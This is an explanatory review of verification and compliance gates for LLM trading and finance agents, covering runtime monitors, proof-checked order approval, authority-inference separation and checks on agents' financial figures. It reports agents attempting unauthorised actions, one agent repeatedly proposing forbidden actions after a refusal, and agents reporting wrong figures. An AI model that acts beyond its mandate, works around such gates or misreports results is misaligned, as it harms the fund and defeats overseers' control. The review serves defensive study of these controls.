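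*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 of the studies. One of the reviewed systems, Agent-C, translates temporal rules into constraints for an SMT solver and applies them while the model is still writing its tool call. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C steers the model to one that complies. In tests on retail and airline tasks, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025.

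Another system, AgentProof, checks the workflow before the agent starts. Of the 18 workflows checked, 55% broke a rule about human approval. The check took less than a second for workflows with up to 5,000 steps. This works only if the steps are known in advance, so it could suit the trading workflows that Public's customers approve once and then switch on, but not an agent that reads the news and decides what to do next.

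A monitor can check each action as such an agent proposes it, but it can't predict later proposals. Dantas and colleagues conclude that monitors' guarantees cover single steps or short stretches, and that the verified systems they reviewed handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. This can matter to a fund after only two orders. Suppose the agent proposes selling $4 million of one retailer's shares, then buying $4 million of another's. The gate passes the sale and then blocks the purchase because it would break the holding limit. The fund has obeyed every rule but holds $4 million in unplanned cash. If the agent submits both orders together, the gate can approve or reject them as a pair, but it can't ensure that the market fills both.

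### The Lean-Agent Protocol

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) proposes having a proof checker approve each trade. The design, called the Lean-Agent Protocol, uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks each proof.

The protocol has a configuration phase and a trading phase. During configuration, compliance officers write their rules in English. One rule in the paper is almost identical to the example fund's trade limit. Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the rules into Lean, repairs any errors that the Lean compiler reports, and stores the result. The compiler can confirm that the code is logically well formed, but not that it means the same as the English rule.

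During trading, software intercepts each order the agent proposes, adds current figures such as the available capital, and turns the order into a mathematical statement. For the $2 million purchase, the statement about the holding limit could be as simple as this:

```
example : 8 + 2 ≤ 10 := by decide
```

Lean accepts this line but would reject it with 3 in place of 2. If the proof succeeds, the order goes to the broker; otherwise, the gate blocks the order and records the error.

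Rashie calls an order with a failed proof "refuted". The word is accurate for sums like this one, because Lean has a procedure that always proves or disproves them. For more complicated rules, Lean may fail to prove a true statement, and the gate would then block an order that the rules permit. The limits would still hold, but the fund would want to know how often this happens.

According to Rashie, the protocol offers certainty on the level of cryptography within microseconds and directly satisfies the Market Access Rule. The paper links to code and a demonstration but reports no measurements of its own, such as the rate of translation errors, response times or the number of orders checked. The first stage of its planned future work is a trial alongside human compliance reviewers, which would measure translation errors.

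The speed claim rests on a figure of 5 microseconds from Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about which users may access which resources. Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and compare its results with those of a version written in Rust. In those tests, the Lean model took an average of 5 microseconds to evaluate an access request and the Rust version took 7. The 5 microseconds do not include the time needed to collect the fund's holdings, turn an order into a mathematical statement, or find and check a proof of it.

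Rashie argues that the slow work of finding proofs happens in the configuration phase. But a statement about this morning's order and holdings can't be proved until the agent proposes the order. Cedar suggests a simpler arrangement, in which engineers prove once, in advance, that a checking program passes only orders that obey the rules, and then run that program on each order. The guarantee is the same, and no order needs a new proof. The time saved would hardly matter to the example fund, because the language model usually takes seconds to produce an order.

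The legal claim has weaknesses too. Rashie argues that a filter based on probabilities fails the rule's requirement of "direct and exclusive control" because it might let a forbidden order through. In the regulation, however, this phrase means that the broker, rather than a customer or supplier, must control the checks. A fixed limit is still the more natural way to enforce a capital threshold, but the rule also requires an annual review and a certificate signed by the chief executive, which no gate can provide. Rashie also describes the rule as a response to Knight's loss, although the SEC had adopted it 21 months earlier.

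### Tying the approval to the order

Even a correct check does not help if the order that reaches the broker differs from the one the gate approved. Gong and colleagues at University College London designed authority–inference separation (AIS) to prevent this. In AIS the agent cannot place trades. It fills in a structured form with the asset, amount, recipient, trading venue, and the mandate it is acting under. Separate software checks the form and, if it passes, issues a signed digital approval.

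The approval contains an expiry time, a single-use number and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the form. Changing any field in the form changes the hash. The software that connects to the broker recomputes the hash and checks all three items before it sends anything. An approval for a $2 million purchase will not work for a $3 million order or work a second time.

Gong and colleagues summarise the design in seven invariants, conditions that must hold at all times:

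| Invariant | What it means for the example fund | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing gives no authority | The model can suggest an order but cannot send one | Comparison with an agent that has direct access |
| Every action has a named actor and owner | Each order identifies the agent, its mandate and the person responsible | Recording of the details, not whether the mandate is sound |
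| Approval applies to one exact action | Approval for $2 million does not fit $3 million | Changes to recipient, amount, asset and payment route |
| No path avoids the check | Every connection to the broker demands an approval | Direct and alternative paths |
| Approval is brief and single-use | It expires and works once | Four attempts at reuse |
| Every decision has a fixed reason code | "Holding limit exceeded", not the model's own explanation | Recording of the codes, not whether they satisfy the law |
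| Others can replay the decision | An auditor can rerun the check from stored inputs | Format and replay, not whether the inputs are true |

An experiment compared three versions of the software on 48 prepared cases from corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Eight cases were legitimate, 36 were attempts at unauthorised actions, and four involved a service that the supplier never delivered. All three versions accepted the eight legitimate cases. The version that gave the agent direct access carried out all 36 unauthorised actions. The version with common checks inside the agent's own software carried out 20, and the third version, AIS, carried out none.

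These counts do not estimate how often each design would fail in practice. Gong and colleagues wrote the cases and all three versions themselves, and they did not use a language model. The middle version blocked actions with excessive amounts, wrong assets, expired mandates or missing approvals. Many of its 20 failures follow from its definition. For example, it had no single-use approvals, so it could not detect when an approval was reused. Gong and colleagues note that scores of exactly 0% or 100% are expected when a mechanism is either compulsory or absent.

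The experiment shows that the mechanisms work as described in the cases tested, but it did not cover many orders arriving at once, stolen keys, or a fault in the approving software. The invariants are design requirements, and Gong and colleagues say that these requirements do not prove an implementation correct. Someone would still have to verify the AIS implementation, as the solver did for the example fund's rule, and AIS is a much larger program.

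### What a gate costs

Running the checks takes time, but few researchers have measured how much. Of the six enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only AgentSpec had a reported time in milliseconds, and that was the time to evaluate each rule. None of the 38 studies reported how much the checks lengthen a whole task.

A larger drawback may be that the agent leaves work unfinished. In one study, a monitor stopped up to 94% of an agent's forbidden actions on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, but in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and within the rules. After a refusal, it often kept proposing other forbidden actions and got stuck. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding in the literature they reviewed, but they give it their lowest rating for certainty. The finding comes from a single study of two fairly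 small models (9 billion and 20 billion parameters), and more capable models may respond better to a refusal.

Agent-C, by contrast, raised the share of useful task outcomes with GPT-5 from 66.1% to 70.6%, because it replaced forbidden calls with permitted ones. This suggests that a gate should return information about permitted alternatives along with a refusal. When it blocks the $3 million order, it can report that the limit still allows $2 million, and the agent can decide whether the smaller purchase is worth making.

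The evidence for good results is no stronger than the evidence for bad ones. Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims in the field and gave seven of them the lowest rating, including the claim that monitors can achieve full compliance in restricted settings. A later check found ten eligible studies that their original search had missed. They list ten open problems, including long plans, plans that change along the way, groups of agents, and attacks on the verification software. The claim that an agent remains useful behind a gate like the example fund's depends on these studies, although the arithmetic behind the gate does not.

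For a fund, the harm from a blocked order also depends on whether it is a purchase or a sale. A blocked purchase leaves the fund with cash and usually means a missed gain at worst, while a blocked sale leaves it holding shares that may still be falling. AIS blocks every order when it cannot confirm the figures it needs, so if the fund's price data failed during a crash, the gate would also stop a sale that would bring an oversized holding back under 10%. Gong and colleagues therefore require firms to prepare a manual route before any outage, with named approvers, its own limits, and a record that staff later reconcile with the other records.

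## Does the formal rule say what the written rule means?

The proof that no sequence of approved orders can break the example fund's limits assumed that the formal rules match what the fund's managers meant. Formalisation means translating a rule written in ordinary language into logic or code that a machine can check. A proof checker cannot confirm that this translation is right, because it works only with the formal rule.

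### One sentence, three rules

Suppose the fund's written trade limit is "no trade above 10% of available daily capital". So far the gate has applied this limit to each order separately. A compliance officer could equally take "daily" to mean that the day's trades combined must stay within 10%. "Available" allows a third reading, in which each purchase reduces the available capital and the next one may use only 10% of what is left.

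Let *C* be the capital at the start of the day ($50 million), *t* the total the fund has already bought that day, and *v* the value of the proposed purchase. The agent proposes four $4 million purchases, each in a different company whose shares the fund does not yet own, so the holding limit does not affect them.

| Reading | Formula | Purchases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each order, against the morning's capital | *v* ≤ 0.10 × *C* | All four |
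| Each order, against the capital left | *v* ≤ 0.10 × (*C* − *t*) | The first three |
| The day's total, against the morning's capital | *t* + *v* ≤ 0.10 × *C* | Only the first |

If the limit is based on the capital left, it blocks the fourth purchase, because the first three reduce that capital from $5 million to $4.6 million, then $4.2 million, then $3.8 million.

All three formulas compile, and each is consistent with the fund's other rules. An SMT solver can show that the formulas differ by returning a case where their results disagree, such as a second $4 million purchase on the same day. It can't determine whether the managers would allow that purchase, because no formula contains that information. The Lean-Agent Protocol has the same limitation, since Lean would accept whichever version the translating AI wrote.

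The solver can also show that the daily-total formula is the strictest, since any purchase that passes it passes the other two. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) calls a formula sufficient if the intended rule allows everything the formula allows. A gate needs only a sufficient formula, not an exact match, and the daily total is sufficient under all three readings. But if the managers meant the limit to apply to each order, the gate would block $12 million of purchases that they wanted to permit. And if "trade" includes sales, the fund could sell no more than $5 million of shares a day, even in a crash.

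### How a language model writes a formula

An engineer usually gives the LLM the written rule and a list of variables with their descriptions, and asks for a formula in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. If the solver rejects the code, the model receives the error message and tries again. The list of variables limits what the formula can express. If it contains *C* and *v* but not *t*, the model can write only the per-order version of the fund's rule.

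Compiling the code catches malformed formulas but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning, which appear to be more common. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, used a large model to translate 1,000 clauses from loan agreements to train smaller models. The solver could not parse 48 translations, and another check rejected 15 that used undeclared quantities. A separate language model flagged a further 123 as inconsistent with the clause, though that model can make mistakes too.

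### Testing formulas on known cases

One way to test a formula's meaning is to apply it to a case whose outcome is known. For *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) collected 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator penalised a firm. For each case, an LLM translated the relevant law and the facts into formulas. A solver checked that the legal formulas could all be true at once, then added the facts and the statement that no penalty applied. Together these should produce a contradiction, because the regulator did impose a penalty. If the solver found none, the LLM had to revise its formulas.

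The paper's score of 0.8621 is the share of cases (75 of 87) in which the model's first translation into code passed a manual review of its logic and its fit with the case. Any case that needed a revision counted as incorrect. The score cannot measure how well the system tells lawful from unlawful conduct, because all 87 cases were violations. A formula that penalised every firm would pass the contradiction test, and only the manual review could catch it.

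Hsia and colleagues also used the solver to find the smallest change in the facts that would make each firm compliant, and report a score of 100% for this task. They used the solver's own output as the correct answer, so this score was almost guaranteed.

One case shows that a valid calculation can still give incomplete advice. An insurer's capital was about 111% of its risk-based requirement, and it had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. The solver's remedy was to carry out the plan. However, the paper's formulas also require an insurer with so little capital to meet conditions on the removal of a person and the approval of assets. The system leaves open any facts that the case description does not mention, so the solver could treat both conditions as already met.

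FormaFin formalises loan covenants, which are conditions a borrower has to keep meeting, and uses the limits in them as tests. An example is "Total Debt to EBITDA of not more than 3.0 to 1.0", where EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. A borrower with $280 million of debt and $100 million of EBITDA has a ratio of 2.8 and complies. Its EBITDA could fall by 6.7%, or its debt could rise by $20 million, before it breached the covenant. A language model small enough for a lender to run on its own computers translates each clause once. A solver then uses each quarter's figures, without checking them, to compute whether the borrower complies and how far its earnings could fall or its debt could rise before a breach.

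After learning from the large model's translations, the small model is trained on clauses that have no reference translation. It writes four versions of a formula for each clause, and the solver tests each version just below, at and just above the stated limit. If the maximum ratio is 3.0, a correct formula allows 2.94 and 3.0 and rejects 3.06. Versions that pass more tests earn a higher reward, and training makes the model more likely to write formulas like them.

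Hall and Eiers tested the result on 143 clauses from US loan agreements, using 1,064 sets of figures they constructed and 2,527 questions about compliance, earnings and debt. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 94.8% when it wrote the formulas and the solver did the arithmetic. Before this training, the same model scored 64.8% when it read the clauses and answered directly. The best of the larger models that answered directly scored 88.8%.

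Those scores cover only the figures in the test. A solver can prove whether two formulas agree for every permitted set of figures, dates and conditions, and by that standard 80.9% of the 7-billion-parameter model's formulas matched the benchmark's reference formulas. Over three training runs, 397 formulas gave the right result in every test case, but 50 of them (12.6%) differed from the reference on other permitted inputs. Of those 50, 47 applied a covenant before its start date, and no test case used a date that early.

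The example fund could easily make the same kind of mistake. Tests with purchases of $4.9 million, $5 million and $5.1 million at the start of the day give identical results for all three versions of its rule, because the versions differ only after the first purchase. Engineers would have to include an earlier purchase in the test, and anyone who thinks to do that has probably already noticed the ambiguity. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* proposes a method in which the language model generates the concrete cases and a solver checks the formula against them. This saves work, but a model that has misread the rule may build the same misreading into its test cases.

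### Comparing independent translations

When there are no known answers, engineers can translate a rule several times and use a solver to check whether the translations are equivalent. In FormaFin, two separately trained models agreed on 132 of the 143 clauses. The formulas scored 98.4% on these clauses and 38.4% on the other 11, so disagreement is a good reason to send a clause to an analyst.

Agreement is weaker evidence that a formula is right. Of the 132 formulas the two models agreed on, 19 differed from the reference, and 16 of those differed only on dates up to and including the day a limit took effect. The two models had the same early training, so they could share errors that came from it. Pairs of models from different families agreed on fewer clauses (78–79%) but scored 99.9–100% on those.

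One weakness of the reference formulas is that they come from two language models rather than lawyers, and one of those models also produced the training translations. Hall and Eiers kept a clause only if both models gave it exactly the same limits, which they acknowledge favours simpler clauses. This filter also tends to remove clauses that competent readers would interpret differently, so the scores are weak evidence of accuracy on rules as ambiguous as the fund's trade limit. Even among the remaining clauses, accuracy was lower on those with date schedules or conditions (88.8%) than on the rest (96.3%).

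Acar and Goldweber, working at Amazon Web Services (AWS), tested majority voting on 20 of the company's cloud security rules, with experts judging the results. In five cases, the formula that the largest group of translations agreed on allowed something the rule forbade.

Their alternative ranks the candidate formulas by strictness. It starts from a strict formula that satisfies the written rule and moves to a looser one only if an LLM judges that the additional cases still obey the rule. For the fund, the LLM would have to decide whether the managers' sentence permits a second $4 million purchase on the same day. None of the 20 formulas chosen this way was unsafe. For another 152 rules, Acar and Goldweber inspected only the choices that an LLM judge had flagged. They confirmed three as unsafe, and there may be more among the choices they did not inspect. The LLM's questions are smaller and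 easier to inspect than whether a whole formula is right, but the proof that the method is safe assumes that the LLM never wrongly accepts a looser formula.

### Amazon's 99% claim

AWS sells a formalisation service called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a policy document, such as a bank's mortgage rules, and an LLM translates it into formal rules that the customer can review. When a chatbot later answers a question about the policy, several LLMs independently translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver checks the result against the rules. Each verdict therefore depends on the translations of both the policy and the chatbot's answer. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's software has to block bad answers.

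The launch announcement, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, gives the 99% figure in its title without describing the test behind it. *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) is more specific, giving the figure as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". AWS was still advertising 99% in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). These are the vendor's own claims, and so are the results in a paper by the service's developers, but the paper gives enough detail to show what a figure of this size can mean.

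An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, ran 563 questions and answers about policy documents through the service three times each, which made 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the formal rules beforehand. The strictest setting, which requires three translations to agree, gave these results:

| Measure | Result | How it is calculated |
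|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 99.4% | 10 wrong "valid" verdicts in 1,689 decisions |
| Precision | 94.4% | 169 of 179 "valid" verdicts were right |
| Recall | 14.9% | 169 of 1,131 correct answers received a "valid" verdict |
| Accuracy | 42.4% | 717 of 1,689 decisions were right |

The paper bases soundness on wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, so a checker that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report recall. For a bank that relies on a "valid" verdict, precision is more useful, and about one approval in 18 on this test was wrong. The recall of 14.9% is hard to reconcile with the claim of 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses, unless AWS measured the 99% on much easier material or after people had corrected the rules.

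Requiring agreement between translations reduced the number of wrongly approved answers from 27 to 10, but the service recognised more of the correct answers (28%) when it used a single translation. An and colleagues argue that a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, since the chatbot can revise a refused answer or pass the question to a person. That is a reasonable priority for a mortgage chatbot, as long as the bank has enough staff to handle the answers that the service does not approve.

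AWS's documentation is more cautious than its announcements. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that the translation "may contain errors" and that the solver's result is reliable only if the translation is correct. A "valid" verdict covers only what the variables can express. In the documentation's example, the claim that a student may hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note can be judged valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the service does not protect against manipulated input.

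An and colleagues also list "implicit temporal scoping" among the causes of wrong formalisations. The fund's written rule has this problem because it does not make clear whether the 10% applies to an order or to a day.

### Translating back, and asking an expert

In back-translation, a model turns the formula back into English and then formalises that English again. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tried this on 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine. All 64 new formulas were logically equivalent to the originals. Of the 144 formulas for a pump that delivers painkillers, 135 were equivalent at first, and the other nine were equivalent after one round of repair.

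This check shows that the formula and its English description match, but both may differ from the original rule. Translating the per-order version of the fund's limit into English would give "no single order may exceed 10% of the capital available at the start of the day", which translates back into the same formula. The check would give a perfect result even if the managers had meant a daily total. The English description is still useful, because a manager who reads it may notice the mistake without knowing formal logic.

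Expert review is the only one of these checks that can draw on what the managers meant. An and colleagues tested it on the rules for an airline's refund policy. With the unreviewed rules, Amazon's service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 incorrect ones. After reviewers revised the rules, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. Revising the rules for this one policy took several person-hours. Only about a third of the 62 tests were held back from the reviewers, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

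Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when they have to read the formal version. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to rules about who may use which cloud resources. On the hardest part of the task, accuracy was 39% without their tool and 93% with it. The tool writes a plain-language summary of a rule and checks how closely the summary matches it. The rules did not concern finance, but a compliance officer who has to approve a page of formal code in SMT-LIB faces a similar difficulty, and approval from someone who cannot read the code is poor evidence that the translation is right.

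### Numerical limits, open standards and group outcomes

Numerical limits, such as position limits, capital ratios and loan covenants, are the easiest financial rules to formalise because they compare quantities that can be defined in advance. Formalising the definitions can still be much of the work. A loan agreement may take a page to define EBITDA, but FormaFin's benchmark supplies each defined term as a single finished amount, so it does not test this step.

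Open standards use words such as "suitable" or "reasonable", and how they apply depends on the facts of each case. For example, the Market Access Rule requires a broker's controls to be "reasonably designed", and another requirement is that an investment suit the customer. AWS itself advises financial firms that automated reasoning needs precise rules and is not suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment.

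A firm can replace an open standard with a measurable rule, such as that no customer over 70 may hold more than 30% in shares. A gate can enforce this rule perfectly. But 50% might suit a wealthy 75-year-old investing for her grandchildren, and 30% might be far too much for a 35-year-old who needs the money for a house next month. The firm could add conditions to cover these two customers, but nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. The proof would show that the firm followed its substitute rule, and someone would still have to judge whether the recommendation suited the customer.

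Formal rules can still help with some open standards, such as suitability. A gate can block any recommendation for a customer whose income, savings and plans are missing from the file. A firm can hardly judge suitability without this information, although having it does not make a recommendation suitable.

Other rules concern many decisions together. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups and approves exactly those applicants whose debt payments take up no more than a third of their income. If 60 applicants in one group and 40 in the other meet this condition, the approval rates are 60% and 40%, even though every decision follows the lender's rule and the software never uses group membership.

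The same rates can arise in a more troubling way when an LLM has discretion. Suppose all 200 applicants meet the debt limit, and the lender's rules specify only whom it must refuse. The LLM could approve 60 applicants in one group and 40 in the other, perhaps because it reacts to postcodes or writing style, and each decision would still comply with the rules. A gate that checks one application at a time would block nothing in either situation.

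Software can calculate approval rates across many decisions, much as the fund's gate can keep a running total of the day's sales. Someone has to choose which groups to compare, how large a difference to accept and how many applications to wait for. If two groups had the same underlying chance of approval, it would be unremarkable to see 6 out of 10 approved in one group and 4 out of 10 in the other. With 100 applications in each group, a gap as wide as 60 approvals to 40 would occur only about once in 200 trials.

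A rule about groups can also conflict with a rule about individuals. Suppose the lender decides that the lower approval rate must be at least 80% of the higher one. Under the debt rule, the lower rate is 67% of the higher one. To reach 80%, the lender would have to approve eight more applicants in the second group who exceed the debt limit, or refuse ten in the first group who meet it. Either change breaks the debt rule, so a solver given both rules and all 200 applications would return "unsat". The lender then has to decide which rule to change, which depends on whether the debt limit predicts repayment well enough to justify the difference between the groups.

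### Does formalising a rule expose its ambiguities?

Supporters of formalisation can reply that the written rule was always ambiguous, and that people overlooked this until someone had to write a formula. There is good evidence for this. In the study of dialysis requirements, a model translated each of 64 requirements five times, and for 12 of them the formulas were not all equivalent. One of the 12 required a temperature between 33°C and 40°C, and the translations differed on whether exactly 33°C and 40°C were acceptable. In the airline's policy, the reviewers found a clause under which a passenger "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, with no indication of whether this applied to people who had taken the flight anyway.

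The fund's trade limit partly supports the reply. An engineer who writes the formula by hand has to decide whether it needs *t*, and will probably ask. An LLM can choose a reading without asking anyone, and the ambiguity is then noticed only if another translation differs. Suppose the model writes the daily-total version one time in ten and the per-order version otherwise. Five independent translations would all give the per-order version 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>), and the fund would see no sign of the ambiguity.

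If the translations differ, the solver's counterexample can be put to the managers as a question they can answer without knowing formal logic, such as whether an agent that bought $4 million of one share this morning may buy $4 million of another this afternoon. In the dialysis study, a language model rewrote the 12 ambiguous requirements, and all the translations then agreed. The new wording is clear, but the model may have chosen the wrong reading, so a person still has to approve it.

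The fund's managers may find that they never considered the question. If so, there is no earlier intention for the formula to match, and their answer creates a new rule. They could write that "all purchases on one day together may not exceed 10% of the capital available at the start of that day". The engineer who calculates *t* will then need to know whether it includes orders the broker has not yet filled.

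## Can the figures behind a decision be verified?

The example fund's gate checks each order against the fund's limits, not the agent's reasons for placing it. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to report how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. The agent read the wrong table and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. An agent could sell Walmart shares because of that figure without breaching any of the fund's limits.

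*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong et al., 2026) reports on 1,440 memos about 30 companies, which four agents wrote from official filings. An automated checker compared the memos' 77,272 claims with those filings. Depending on the agent, 1.17% to 1.77% of claims contradicted the filings, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one such claim.

Memos from the agent built on OpenAI's Codex averaged 63 claims, of which 1.77% were wrong. If the errors were independent, about 68% of memos would have contained at least one, since 1 − (1 − 0.0177)<sup>63</sup> ≈ 0.68. The actual share was 37%, because the errors were clustered, with about three in each faulty memo. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they examined. The paper leaves blank the results of its audit of the claims that the checker passed, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

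### What goes wrong in agents' answers

Guan and colleagues started with a dataset of 357 answers by financial agents, 190 of which were labeled as incorrect. They had a language model sort the incorrect answers into five categories by their earliest mistake, then designed a group of checks, called a protocol, for each category.

| Protocol | Typical error | What the check relies on | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
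| Temporal integrity | A figure from the wrong period, or not yet published | Filing dates | 3 (1.6%) |
| Source fidelity | A figure that the source lacks or contradicts | Cited documents and filed data | 145 (76.3%) |
| Comparability | A mix of different companies, units or accounting bases | Recorded periods, units and entities | 8 (4.2%) |
| Accounting integrity | A wrong sum or sign | Recalculation and accounting identities | 2 (1.1%) |
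| Financial-model fidelity | A wrong definition, formula or interpretation | Standard definitions of financial measures | 32 (16.8%) |

Recalculation alone would therefore catch very little, because an agent can divide correctly while using profit and revenue from the wrong year. The exact percentages are less certain, since no person checked the language model's sorting and "source fidelity" is a broad category.

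### How FinVerify reaches a verdict

FinVerify uses a language model to read and fixed code to decide. In its standard form it works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the requested measure, the calculation and each figure used in it. For every figure it must copy a verbatim quote from the evidence and record the period, unit, scale, entity and accounting basis.
2. Fixed code searches the evidence for each quote and checks that the quote contains the number. If not, the code discards the quote, and the figure counts as unsupported.
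3. Fixed rules select the protocols that apply. Source fidelity applies to every numerical claim, while temporal integrity applies only if the question sets a cut-off date.
4. Each selected protocol passes the claim, proves a violation, or abstains because the evidence is insufficient.
5. FinVerify accepts the answer only if every selected protocol passes. It rejects the answer if any protocol proves a violation, and otherwise abstains.

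The second step prevents the language model from inventing a quote, but not from mislabelling a real one. If the model copies last year's revenue correctly but labels it as this year's, the figure still passes the quote check. Guan and colleagues did not measure how often such mislabelling affects the later checks.

The last two protocols in the table can also use Z3, an SMT solver like the one that checked the fund's orders. Let *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the inputs, *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and so on their values, *f* the correct formula and *v* the agent's answer. Z3 looks for a way to satisfy all of the following:

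*x*<sub>*i*</sub> = *b*<sub>*i*</sub> for every input, *r* = *f*(*x*), and |*r* − *s* × *v*| ≤ *τ* for *s* = 1, 1/100 or 100.

Here *r* is the recomputed result. The factor *s* lets 17.5% match 0.175, and the tolerance *τ* is 0.0001 times the largest of |*r*|, |*v*| and 1.

One of the 190 wrong answers concerned the importance of Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment. The agent divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. It had also retrieved the correct denominator, the combined revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%.

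If the company's total revenue is 100, the segment's revenue is 19.1 and the combined figure is about 109.1. The combined figure can exceed the company's total if segments count sales to each other. The correct formula gives *r* = 19.1 / 109.1 = 0.175. The agent's answer is *v* = 19.1, which comes closest to *r* when multiplied by *s* = 1/100, giving 0.191. The gap of 0.016 is larger than the tolerance of 0.0019, so Z3 returns "unsat".

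If FinVerify used the agent's own formula, *r* would be 0.191 and Z3 would return "sat". FinVerify therefore takes the formula from the wording of the question, the company's filing or a registry of standard measures instead. If none of these defines a segment's importance, Z3 has nothing to test. Guan and colleagues do not report FinVerify's verdict on the Caterpillar answer.

In one reported example, the question asked for Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025, and the answer was $8,946 million. FinVerify's language model found four items in the filing excerpt that add up to exactly this amount. The source, period and unit checks passed, and the sum was right.

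FinVerify detected the error because US companies also file their accounts in a machine-readable format called XBRL. It attaches an accounting concept, period and unit to each number, and the filing lists which items make up each subtotal. Texas Instruments' list had a fifth item, inventory of $4,804 million, so the correct total was $13,750 million. Z3 returned "unsat", and FinVerify rejected the answer.

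### Precision against coverage

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, evidence and answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Each pair below lists FinVerify's result first and the judge's second.

| Test set | Precision | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | FinVerify's coverage |
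|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent answers | 76.7% / 56.4% | 69 / 155 of 167 | 21 / 120 of 190 | 81.2% |
| FinQA (passages and tables) | 89.0% / 85.2% | 397 / 150 of 483 | 49 / 26 of 117 | 86.2% |
| TAT-QA (passages and tables) | 92.1% / 93.1% | 501 / 203 of 541 | 43 / 15 of 59 | 93.5% |
| FinanceBench (67 questions on filings) | 87.9% / 69.7% | 29 / 23 of 45 | 4 / 10 of 22 | 74.6% |
| XBRLFiling (subtotals from filings) | 99.8% / 98.4% | 484 / 254 of 501 | 1 / 4 of 99 | 99.3% |

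FinVerify gained precision on the agent answers by being so strict that it accepted only 69 (41%) of the 167 correct ones. It rejected 65 and abstained on the other 33. Even so, 21 of the 90 answers it accepted (23%) were wrong. A fund that acted only on accepted answers would discard most of its agent's correct analysis and still sometimes trade on false figures. The judge was too lenient, accepting 93% of the correct answers but also 63% of the wrong ones.

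On XBRLFiling, by contrast, FinVerify accepted one wrong answer in 596 verdicts. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to authoritative records. XBRLFiling's questions are about subtotals that FinVerify can recompute from filed data, while FinQA and TAT-QA provide only a passage and a table. On TAT-QA, FinVerify rejected four wrong answers, and accepting every answer would have given a precision of 90.9%, almost as high as FinVerify's.

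The explanation is plausible, but the test sets also differ in difficulty, and XBRLFiling suits this method unusually well. Its designers built the questions from the same filed lists of items that FinVerify uses to check the answers, and 591 of the 600 questions had a usable list. The result shows how well the method works when a record contains the answer, but not how many of a fund's questions have such a record.

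The gain on the agent answers may also be overstated. Guan and colleagues derived their five categories from the same 190 errors on which they tested FinVerify, so it could do worse on new ones. FinVerify could read filing tables that the judge could not, so part of its advantage may come from better evidence. Guan and colleagues did not test FinVerify with individual components removed (an ablation), so nobody knows which protocols matter. They present FinVerify as an aid to human reviewers and warn that its acceptance is not an audit opinion.

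### Other ways to check a claim

In *VeriFin*, Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) created XBRLFiling and developed the approach that FinVerify's source and accounting checks build on. Once VeriFin has matched an input to an accounting concept, it takes the value from the filed data, regardless of the number the language model extracted. On the same 600 XBRLFiling answers, it accepted 455 of the 501 right answers and none of the wrong ones. FinVerify accepted 29 more right answers, but also one wrong one.

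Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions, and it never accepted an answer known to be wrong. This evidence is weaker where VeriFin accepted few answers. In two of the 18 combinations of model and question set, it accepted only ten answers each, so its true precision could be as low as 69.2% at the 95% confidence level. With GPT-5.5 on XBRLFiling, it accepted 560, and the lower limit was 99.3%.

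VeriFin also rejected many correct answers. On 403 questions from the third test set, answered by a small model, it accepted 62 correct answers, rejected 71 and abstained on 152 questions. One cause was that it sometimes set up the wrong problem, such as checking a correct 2025 figure against 2026 data. A solver cannot detect this mistake because the constraints it receives are consistent with the wrong year.

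The test questions favoured VeriFin to some extent. Hall and colleagues left out questions that required only qualitative interpretation, and 19 of the 59 definitions in VeriFin's registry were specific to FinanceBench, one of the test sets.

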